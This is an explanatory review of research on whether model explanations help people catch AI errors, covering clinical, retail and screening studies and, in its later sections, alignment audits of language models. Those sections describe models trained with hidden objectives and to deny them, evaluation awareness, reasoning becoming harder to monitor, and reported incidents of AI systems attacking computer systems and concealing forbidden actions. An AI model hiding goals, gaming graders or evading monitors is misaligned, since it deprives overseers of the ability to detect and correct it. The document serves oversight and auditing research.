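Whether doctors see a model's diagnosis before or after making their own may matter more than their years of practice. Xu and colleagues asked some doctors for a diagnosis before showing them the model's, and showed others the model's first. Among doctors given written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the model's diagnosis first. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders, so committing to an answer first may preserve independent judgement without making diagnoses more accurate on average.

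### Checking an explanation and checking an answer

Four of these comparisons can be put on the same scale. The table shows how many percentage points the explanation added to or subtracted from accuracy, compared with the prediction alone. The last column shows the model accuracy at which these gains and losses would cancel out if both stayed the same size.

| Participants and task | Explanation | Model right | Model wrong | Break-even accuracy |
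|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, circuit boards | Heatmap | +5.1 | +10.5 | None: helps either way |
| Radiologists, chest X-rays | Heatmap | +9.7 | −6.9 | 42% |
| Medical students, medicines | Text | +6.3 | −4.9 | 44% |
| Lay people, moles | Text | +4.8 | −6.5 | 58% |

Only the factory workers did better both when the model was right and when it was wrong. Their task also best fits Fok and Weld's thesis that explanations help when people can verify the answer. If the heatmap marks one corner of a circuit board, the worker can compare that corner with the picture of a defect-free board and see whether a component is missing, which confirms or rules out the suspected fault. Being able to check the answer this way would also explain why people with no factory experience improved almost as much.

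In the medical tasks, people could often check the facts in an explanation without learning whether the answer was right. Khanna and colleagues describe a 68-year-old man who had survived a heart attack. The model recommended a statin, and its explanation listed his cholesterol and triglyceride levels. A student could find both levels in his record, but the record did not include the rule behind the recommendation, that statins take priority for such patients.

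The same thing happened with skin photographs. For one harmless but irregular mole, the language model's explanation for a wrong diagnosis of melanoma was that the two halves did not match. A lay person could see that this was true. But they had no way to know that asymmetry, though a plausible sign of melanoma, doesn't distinguish it from an irregular mole. The accurate descriptions that misled doctors in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues probably worked in the same way.

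The type of explanation has a less consistent effect. Text misled the doctors and students who read X-rays and the lay people who judged moles more than heatmaps did. But heatmaps also made radiologists overrule fewer wrong predictions, and similar photographs did slightly more harm than heatmaps when the mole classifier was wrong.

### How often the model is wrong

In each of these four experiments, the model's accuracy was well above the break-even figure, so explanations raised average accuracy. With the effects that Khanna and colleagues measured, explanations would raise average accuracy by 5.2 points for a model that is right 90% of the time, 3.3 points at 73.4%, and 0.7 points at 50%. In practice, the effects would probably also change with the model's accuracy, because people who often see a model fail may stop trusting its explanations.

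An experiment's overall result therefore depends partly on how much wrong advice the researchers include. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice, so anything that made people follow it more often could only improve their accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice might have made performance worse. By contrast, half of the predictions that Jabbour and colleagues showed came from a biased model. That is far more than a hospital should tolerate, but it is a good test of whether explanations protect people from bad predictions.

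To use these results, a hospital would need to know how often its own model is wrong, and for which patients. If its doctors responded to explanations as the medical students did, explanations would slightly harm any group of patients for whom the model was right only 40% of the time.

### What vignettes leave out

Nearly all the medical experiments used vignettes, which are short descriptions of a patient, sometimes with an image. Researchers like them because they know the right answer, can give everyone the same cases, and can show wrong advice without endangering a patient. But doctors usually have more information than a vignette provides. The descriptions in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment averaged 55 words. The doctors who diagnosed skin diseases saw a photograph and could not examine the patient, ask when the rash had appeared, or take a sample.

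Experimental conditions could make explanations look better or worse than they are. Doctors with the patient in the room can check an explanation against more facts and may catch more errors, but those with a full waiting room may not read it at all. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, people took 36 seconds per X-ray without an explanation and 43 seconds with a text explanation, and they had to take breaks to limit fatigue.

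Vignettes also contain unusual proportions of disease. Lesions appeared in 14% of the X-rays that Senoner and colleagues used, which they say is more than radiologists normally see. Heatmaps reduced false alarms in that experiment, but how useful that is depends on how many healthy people a radiologist sees.

These experiments also measured only diagnoses, not what happened to patients. In a hospital, a second reader or a later test may correct a wrong diagnosis. Most of the experiments lasted a single session, so they can't show whether doctors would learn over months which of a model's explanations to distrust.

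The factory experiment came closest to ordinary work. Employees inspected products they knew, at their own workplace and for their normal pay, using an interface modelled on their everyday one. But they judged pictures for only half an hour, and 14% of the boards were faulty. If only one board in a thousand were faulty, workers might stop looking at the heatmaps long before the model made a mistake.

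## Evidence from organisations that use models

In most of the experiments described so far, participants lost at most a small bonus for a mistake. At work, a bad decision can leave a shop without stock or a child in danger. The employer also decides who builds the model, how long staff have for each decision and who must approve an override, all of which may affect how staff respond to an explanation. Randomised experiments in workplaces are rare, so much of the evidence comes from observation and interviews.

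### Two algorithms for stocking shops

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at a large fashion company. The company was Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, according to Brown's article for MIT's business school, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. The company's allocators decide how many of each product to send to each shop. For half of these decisions, they received recommendations from an interpretable algorithm, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine learning model that was much harder to follow and used 16 weeks of sales and other information, such as promotions and holidays.

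When allocators felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the opaque model and performed better with it. According to the researchers, this was not because the opaque model was better, since the two models performed similarly. When allocators overruled the interpretable algorithm, shops ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and earned less revenue. Few studies of explanations measure business results like these.

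To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made allocation decisions. They attribute the overrides to "overconfident troubleshooting", in which allocators who could see the rule made up explanations for how it had produced a surprising number, then changed the number to fit.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the algorithm weights sales from the last three weeks by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, most recent first, and a shop sold 20, 10 and 10 handbags in those weeks. The algorithm recommends sending 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 15. The allocator sees that last week's sales raised the number, assumes a group of tourists caused the rise, and sends 10. If demand really has risen to 15, the shop loses five sales. With the opaque model, the allocator could not have seen what raised the recommendation and would not have had this reason to change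 it. But if the allocator knew about the tourists, the correction would have been sensible, so being able to correct a rule is harmful only when people overestimate what they know.

The experiment does not show that interpretability alone caused the difference, because allocators also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque model. DeStefano and colleagues, quoted by Brown, conclude that this involvement and the model's opacity together raised acceptance. To separate the two effects, the company would have to give every allocator the same model, show its rule to only some of them, and, within each group, tell only some about their colleagues' involvement.

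Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did hold the model fixed in their apartment experiments, and they found the opposite mistake. When the model's prices were far too high, people who saw its formula corrected them too little, whereas the allocators corrected sound recommendations too much. Seeing a model's rule therefore doesn't consistently make people follow its advice more or less, but it can make them worse at judging when to depart from it.

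*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss* (2022) offers a related account, based on another field experiment. Feature attributions look like statements about causes, so they encourage people to draw on their own causal beliefs. This could help or mislead an employee, depending on whether those beliefs are accurate.

Results from the fashion chain Zara suggest that clearer information can make people more willing to follow a model. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, examines how closely Zara's managers followed software that recommended clearance prices. IESE Insight, a business school magazine, reports that most managers overrode the recommendations more often when they had too many to check. Zara then gave managers feedback on their revenue and made it easier to interpret, and those who had overridden the software most began to follow it more. However, the feedback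 showed managers the results of their decisions, not how the software chose prices.

### Screening proposals for health projects

In 2026 the press widely reported that explanations from AI had made people worse at catching its mistakes. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) first described the experiment behind these reports. The researchers worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for socially useful start-ups and rejects about half of the entries in a first screening. They selected 48 of the 531 entries to a health equity competition and asked 228 people to pass or reject them.

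Screeners apply five criteria. Three are matters of fact, such as whether the project has at least a prototype. The other two call for judgement, above all whether the proposal is good enough to send to an outside reviewer. After seeing examples of decisions from the previous year, GPT-4 assessed each of the 48 entries on each criterion and recommended passing 20. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4's recommendations alone, or recommendations with a written rationale for each criterion.

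| How often screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's | No AI | Recommendation only | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| GPT-4 recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| GPT-4 recommended rejecting on a factual criterion | 59% | about 80% | about 80% |
| GPT-4 recommended rejecting on a criterion of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The recommendations had a large effect everywhere. The rationales made a clear difference only when GPT-4 rejected an entry on a criterion that required judgement, where they raised screeners' agreement with GPT-4 by about 12 percentage points. Unaided screeners also disagreed with GPT-4 most often on these rejections. For these rejections, the effects on MIT Solve's own staff and reviewers did not differ detectably from the effects on other participants.

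More agreement did not mean better choices. In the first version of the paper, screeners who saw only recommendations chose entries that outside judges rated more highly than those chosen by screeners who also saw rationales or had no AI. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later version, reports that both groups with AI did better than unaided screeners, but that rationales added no improvement. The 2026 version, quoted in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), again reports better decisions only for recommendations without rationales. The versions differ on whether people with rationales outperformed people with no AI, but rationales did not improve on the recommendation alone in any of them.

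The 2026 version also introduces the "productive override", in which a person notices that a recommendation is wrong and rejects it. The researchers say rationales made these overrides less common by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". Screeners with rationales turned down more entries that a four-member expert panel thought should advance. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* adds that they passed fewer entries that the panel would have rejected. At MIT Solve, a weak entry that passes the first screening wastes a reviewer's time, but the reviewer can still reject it, whereas nobody looks again at a good entry that fails.

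Records of mouse clicks offer some support for the idea that screeners relied on rationales instead of checking for themselves. When GPT-4 rejected an entry on a factual criterion and gave a rationale, screeners who clicked around the application more often were more likely to overrule it. But the researchers did not assign how much each screener clicked, and screeners who already disagreed with GPT-4 may have clicked more to find support for their view.

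Time pressure may have made the rationales more harmful. Screeners had two and a half minutes per entry, and each rationale was about 200 words long. At 240 words a minute, reading all five would take more than four minutes, not counting time spent on the application itself. A hurried screener could hardly have both read the reasons and checked them. With more time, rationales might do less harm, or even some good.

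Of the 228 evaluators, 156 were students or recent graduates from outside MIT Solve, although press accounts describe all of them as experienced. Lane and colleagues call the rationales plausible narratives, not insights into how GPT-4 reached its recommendation. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about persuasive text under time pressure, and much weaker evidence about tools that reveal how a model works. It also relied on experts' opinions of the entries, and nobody yet knows which of the projects would have improved anyone's health.

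### Radiologists and child-welfare workers

Observers who spend months in a workplace can find out what people do outside the conditions set by a field experiment. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is a study of radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The radiologists used AI tools to look for breast cancer, look for lung cancer and estimate the age of children's bones.

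In all three departments, the tools' results often conflicted with the radiologist's first judgement and came with no explanation, which left the radiologists less certain than before. Only those diagnosing lung cancer regularly took the results into account. They had developed ways of questioning a result and relating it to what they knew. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and the tools contributed little to their final judgements.

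This is good evidence that opacity can stop professionals from using advice, a problem that experiments may miss if they require everyone to look at the model's output. It does not show that explanations would have led to better diagnoses, because the departments differed in their tools, tasks and habits, and the study did not measure patients' outcomes. The radiologists wanted reasons, but in the vignette experiments doctors given reasons sometimes accepted wrong advice more often.

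People can also catch errors without any explanation of the model. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there use a risk score to help decide whether to investigate a family. For a time, a technical fault gave the software some incorrect inputs, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. The researchers later calculated what those scores should have been.

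Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not need to know how the model worked, because they could compare the score with the allegation they had heard from the caller and the family's history, which they could look up. Doctors reading a vignette have much less evidence to compare with a model's output.

Because nobody planned the fault, the study is closer to an experiment than most observational studies are. It shows that experienced staff did not follow some wrong scores in real cases, where a mistake mattered. It can't show whether an explanation would have helped them catch more, since no group of workers received one. The researchers also judged errors against the corrected score, which is only a prediction, so a worker who disagreed with both scores might have been right about the child.

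### Who uses explanations

Staff at the hotline and the hospital were deciding single cases, but interviews suggest that explanations get more use among engineers. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Most of the explanation tools in use served machine learning engineers debugging their own models, and far fewer served the end users whom the models affected.

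Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 people who worked with machine learning in industry. They described interpretation as continuing throughout a project and involving several kinds of staff. A data scientist might show a subject specialist the model's most influential inputs, and the two would compare them with what the specialist expected. A mismatch could reveal an error in the data or teach the specialist something.

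The interviews suggest that developers use explanations more than people who act on single predictions do. This fits the cases in which researchers found shortcuts by examining a model. But the interviews don't show whether explanations improved the developers' work. An engineer who found a bug with a heatmap can't say how long ordinary testing would have taken to find it. Neither group of researchers drew a random sample of companies, so the interviews also can't reliably show how common this use is.

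Both sets of interviews also predate the spread of language models, which can easily produce a fluent rationale for any recommendation. Wright reports that organisations in Australia and New Zealand now use AI to assess funding applications, job candidates and bids for contracts, and that many of these systems have built-in explanations. More of the people who decide individual cases may therefore see explanations now than in 2020.

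Opinion surveys are a poor guide to whether people who use models read the explanations. *Explanations on Mute*, a Harvard Business School AI Institute article about Chan's loan experiment, cites a figure that 85% of businesses consider transparency critical to winning consumers' trust. In the experiment, people avoided explanations that might have made a profitable choice uncomfortable.

Managers may have similar reasons to avoid bad news about a model they have championed. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) cites studies in which managers continued with failing products despite better information about their prospects. An AI summary of customer complaints is not biased by a stake in the product, but a manager can easily quote only the convenient parts. The paper reports no known direct research on which effect is stronger. It is similarly unclear whether a manager would act on an unwelcome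 explanation of a model shortly before its planned release.

### What European law assumes

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and medicine. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and override it. People affected by some decisions can also ask for an explanation of the system's role.

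Under the Act as adopted, these duties were to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, and in August 2027 for AI in products that other European laws already regulate, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively.

The Act assumes that people who can interpret an output are better able to oversee it. The screening experiment casts doubt on using rationales for this purpose, since they made people less likely to correct GPT-4's mistakes. This result does not contradict the Act as a whole, which warns against overreliance and does not require a persuasive rationale with every recommendation. The Act also requires providers to state how accurate a system is, and in Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, that information helped people at least as much as any explanation.

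The child-welfare study suggests that oversight also depends on things an explanation can't supply, such as independent information about the case and the authority to disagree. Okoone recommends that companies test their own oversight by checking whether reviewers catch planted or already known errors, and by recording how often overrides improve the result. A hospital or lender could run these checks with and without explanations, then track what happens to the patients or loans.

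## Audits of large language models

A company that has trained a large language model must decide whether to release it, train it further or, if problems appear later, withdraw it. Ordinary tests cover only the situations that testers think of, and a model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Developers therefore also carry out alignment audits, which investigate whether a model has objectives or habits they did not intend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, treats such audits as one part of oversight, along with monitoring models in use and investigating incidents (*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, 2026).

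An auditor can question the model, search its training data or examine its internal activity. Examining internal activity requires more access and work than questioning the model, so its value for a release decision depends on how much it adds to the other two methods.

### How an auditor uses a sparse autoencoder

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers usually find these hard to interpret one at a time, because a model can spread one concept over many numbers and use the same number for several concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list in terms of a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In its standard form, it turns activations x into features f, and f back into an approximation x̂:

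f = max(0, Wx + b), x̂ = Df + c.

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activity.

Suppose a model has two activations and three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The activations (4, 3) equal four units of the first feature plus three of the second, or five units of the third alone. Both versions are exact, but the penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favors the single feature. Researchers hope that such a feature matches one concept in the model.

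An audit then goes roughly as follows:

1. Researchers train the autoencoder on activations from one layer of the model, collected over a large body of text.
2. They label the features, usually by having another language model describe the passages that activate each one most.
3. The auditor runs the suspect model on a set of prompts and lists the most active features.
4. The auditor looks for a theme in the labels and forms a hypothesis about the model's behaviour.
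5. The auditor tests the hypothesis by questioning the model about that theme, or by steering, which means raising or lowering a feature while the model runs and watching how its output changes.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) describe a case where interpretability helped an auditor. They trained a model to argue subtly against AI regulation. An auditor that could only talk to the model never discovered this behavior. When the auditor also had a list of the features most active over 50 generic prompts, it saw labels such as "AI governance and oversight" and "regulatory frameworks". It then asked the model about regulation and confirmed the behavior.

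A list with nothing suspicious on it is much harder to interpret. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features. Three of the four leading designs they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the features are right, as in the example above, where (4, 3) has two exact descriptions. Recovering features from real activations may be easier or harder, but nobody has a list of the true features to check against. The features also depend on the autoencoder's training text, as Lee and colleagues point out, so a concept that was rare in that text may have no feature.

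### Four teams and a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported the best-known human audit of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, even where the graders were wrong. The training material included invented documents about the graders' supposed biases, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

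Three of the four teams had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find the objective.

The result is good evidence that access helps an auditor, but it doesn't show how much examining internals helped, because the fourth team lacked both the parameters and the training data. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed a team with the data but no view of the internals, and preferably several teams of each kind. The data were also unusually informative because they included documents that described the biases outright. If a model picks up an unintended objective by accident, its training data may contain no such description, and internal tools might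 matter more.

### Auditing benchmarks

AuditBench uses 56 models and thousands of automated audits, instead of one model and four teams. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. They implanted each one in Llama 3.3 70B, an older model from Meta, by training it on either example conversations or invented documents. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. Models trained on documents admitted the behaviour in answer to about 51% of direct questions before this last step, and about 2% after the stronger method.

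The auditor, an AI agent built on Claude, could talk to the model in every audit. The researchers compared 13 sets of tools, running 16 audits with each set on every model. After each audit the agent listed up to ten suspected behaviours, and the audit succeeded if one of them was right.

The agent succeeded about 37% of the time with conversation alone. The best tools raised its success rate above 50%. These tools were behavioural, with a second language model writing many varied prompts and the agent reading all the replies. One model, for example, praised researchers from Anthropic extravagantly and treated everyone else normally. When the agent had the model itself write messages from imaginary users, some of those users worked at Anthropic, and its replies to them revealed the habit.

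Internal tools did less well overall, but the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, had large successes. On one group of models trained on documents, it beat plain conversation for 8 of the 14 behaviours, and it raised detection of opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88%. Sparse autoencoders helped only occasionally. Internal tools helped mainly on the models that were easier to audit, but developers most need help with the hard ones.

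Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool's output often contained the evidence but the agent still failed. Agents tried a good tool five or ten times and went back to conversation, followed false leads, or saw the behaviour and dismissed it as incidental. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap. The same thing happened in the experiments with clinicians, who saw heatmaps that showed a model's bias and still followed the model.

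Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, and the scoring didn't penalise the agent for wrong guesses. The success rates therefore don't measure false alarms, which matter a great deal because they could lead a company to delay a sound model. Sheshadri and colleagues report that some tools made harmless behaviour look suspicious.

Other comparisons are more favorable to internal methods. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and a second copy to rebuild the activations from the description. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the description must contain much of their information. On a benchmark in which agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents with these descriptions did better than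 agents without them, and some succeeded without seeing the training data.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons, which need no additional training or labelled examples. Comparing each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. This comparison requires the original model, which a developer has but an outside auditor may not. For detecting harmful text, neurons were usually less accurate than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

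### Useful features, small gains

A sparse autoencoder might not help an auditor, either because its features contain too little information or because the auditor doesn't use that information. The decision-theory framework described earlier can distinguish these causes, and Guo and colleagues applied it to a simulated audit. They trained two networks on online comments and included toxic comments in the training data of only one. The judge, a fairly small language model called Qwen3-14B, saw an input and the features that mattered most for that input, and had to say whether the network had been trained on toxic comments.

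| Features shown | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

Five features led to about four more correct judgements in every 100. An ideal reasoner would have gained far more and would have needed little beyond the first three features. Qwen3-14B kept improving with the fourth and fifth, which suggests it had not extracted all the information in the first three. Guo and colleagues conclude that auditors might need training to use such features.

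The experiment supports that conclusion for one language model on one easy question with two possible answers. Real auditors don't know which fault they are looking for. A person who understands toxicity in online comments might have done better than Qwen3-14B, or might have been misled by a plausible label.

### Internal evidence in release assessments

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities, its risks and the tests they ran. Anthropic's assessments of its Claude models include the most prominent uses of evidence from inside the model. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, discusses one of them in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the model could recognise that it was in a test, which is called evaluation awareness. This makes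 good behaviour in the test weaker evidence, because the model may behave differently elsewhere.

Steering can help check whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test. Researchers find the pattern of activations that goes with recognising a test, subtract it while the model runs, and repeat the test. The original result deserves more confidence if misbehaviour stays rare, and was misleading if misbehaviour becomes common. Nobody can do this by reading the model's replies, so it is one of the clearest ways internal access could change a release decision. It also does not require a full account of how the model works, and Nanda uses the case to argue for simple methods.

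Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their descriptions of activations in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions helped them diagnose worrying behaviours and revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. The researchers checked these findings by other means, such as varying the prompts. The assessors learned of the unspoken cases from the descriptions and would have missed them if they had read only the model's written reasoning.

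The published account of Opus 4.6 does not show whether the internal findings changed the decision, because it consists of case studies, with no second assessment in which the same people decide without those findings. A developer could add a comparison with little extra work. One group of assessors would see the ordinary test results and the transcripts, and another would also see the internal findings. Each group would recommend release, further training or delay before learning what the other had concluded.

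*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing the value of such findings. An automated system looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary use and explained it by editing the prompt and rerunning the model. In one case, Google's Gemma made a coding error, apparently because the function's parameters had misleading names. Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether a particular edit, such as renaming the parameters, would change the behaviour. In one condition it saw only the transcript. In others it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural-language description of the activations, or a sparse autoencoder.

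None of the three tools improved the predicting model's predictions overall, although the researchers had chosen each one because it had helped in earlier auditing games. This held for two target models and three families of predicting model. Some descriptions helped, such as the one for the coding error, which mentioned a random integer "between min and max" and so pointed to the parameter names. Others left out the relevant fact or were misleading, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the transcript already showed, but almost never indicated whether one had caused the other.

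Karvonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, apply this to the company's system cards. A card might include the claim that a model viewed a workaround to its permissions as legitimate. This reassures readers only if it implies that the model would have stopped had it thought the workaround illegitimate, which is the kind of causal claim the tools failed to support. The researchers recommend treating such claims as suggestive until someone tests them experimentally. They add that most case studies in system cards leave out what a person could have concluded from the transcript alone.

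The experiment may understate how useful internal tools are. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and anyone could find the right answer by running the edited prompt. Developers use internal tools mainly where no such check exists. A model that writes code to deceive a grader may also have a clearer internal representation of what it is doing than a model that makes a coding mistake. Karvonen and colleagues consider this possible, but they don't find it encouraging that the tools failed where the answers could be checked.

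### Changes of priority at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests absent from the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which fit a weighted sum of the model's activations to labelled examples. Because of this and related work, the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

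Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a similar result for tasks closer to auditing. Sparse autoencoders at first seemed good at exposing shortcuts and poor-quality data, but simpler methods did about as well. The researchers don't rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

These results are evidence against sparse autoencoders more than against examining a model's internals, since a linear probe also works on activations. But before an auditor can use a probe, someone must name the thing to look for and collect examples of it. TCAV had the same limitation in the tests with planted shortcuts. A sparse autoencoder can suggest a theme that nobody had thought of, as it did with AI regulation, and comparisons that use a target named in advance don't measure this ability.

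In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It would now judge its work by results on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems that stand in for real safety problems, and would try prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's reasoning before more complicated methods.

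Critics think this standard will select the wrong research. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that if internal methods have to compete with behavioural ones on a task score, the work that survives will be whatever scores best, whether or not it produced any understanding. This is a fair worry for a research programme, which may need years to produce useful results. It has little force for a company's decision about a release this month, because the company should use whichever method finds more faults.

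Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction for partly different reasons. It used to aim mainly for a complete account of the mechanisms inside neural networks. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026), it now concentrates on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, though it is continuing some basic research.

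Lindsey mentions recent incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. This is a natural question for interpretability, and it is similar to the causal questions on which Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from three of the available tools.

### Less visible reasoning

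Lindsey's other main reason is that written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

AISI published its own evidence a day earlier, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One measure is the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model can solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition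 student an estimated 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before.

This makes METR's tests less reassuring, because models in those tests had to work through complicated hints in writing. A hidden influence can be more elaborate if a model can do more without writing. Recent models are also better at leaving out particular content when told to, although they still have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

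The trend also affects comparisons between internal and behavioural tools. In the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, the transcript alone worked as well as any internal tool. If future transcripts contain less of the reasoning, the same internal tools might look better only because the transcripts have become less useful.

### Whether internals can provide assurance

Assurance requires more than a method that occasionally finds faults, because the developer wants grounds for believing that no serious fault remains. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, the research organisation FAR.AI makes the case for methods that examine a model's internals. It argues that behavioural monitoring can't detect what a model knows but doesn't express, and that it needs a trusted monitor capable enough to supervise the model, which becomes harder to find as models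 improve. These are strong reasons to want internal methods, but they don't show that the current ones work.

Neel Nanda, who helped to found the field, no longer expects interpretability to provide guarantees. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. In a passage quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says that networks are too messy for anyone to understand enough of them to give the robust guarantees that some people want. Nanda still thinks the field has achieved useful things.

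Describing activations in ordinary language is also risky, because a fluent description may include thoughts that the model never had. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that nobody can trace which part of the activations produced a given description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training method does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so they checked their case studies by other means.

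A positive finding can be useful despite these weaknesses, because the auditor can test it. If a feature suggests that a model is hostile to regulation, the auditor can ask the model about regulation, and a false lead wastes some time. A finding that nothing is wrong can't be checked in a comparable way. An internal audit can therefore give a developer good reason to delay a release, but with present tools a clean result is only a weak reason to go ahead.

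An audit that finds no faults would be stronger evidence that a model is sound if internal tools caught faults that behavioural tests miss. Suppose behavioural tests catch 60% of faulty models and internal tools catch 30%. Together they catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 72% if they fail independently, 60% if internal tools catch only models that behavioural tests also catch, and 90% if the two catch entirely different models. AuditBench gives some reason to expect overlap, since internal tools helped mainly on the easier models. But the overlap is not complete, because an internal tool revealed some behaviours in AuditBench that conversation never did.
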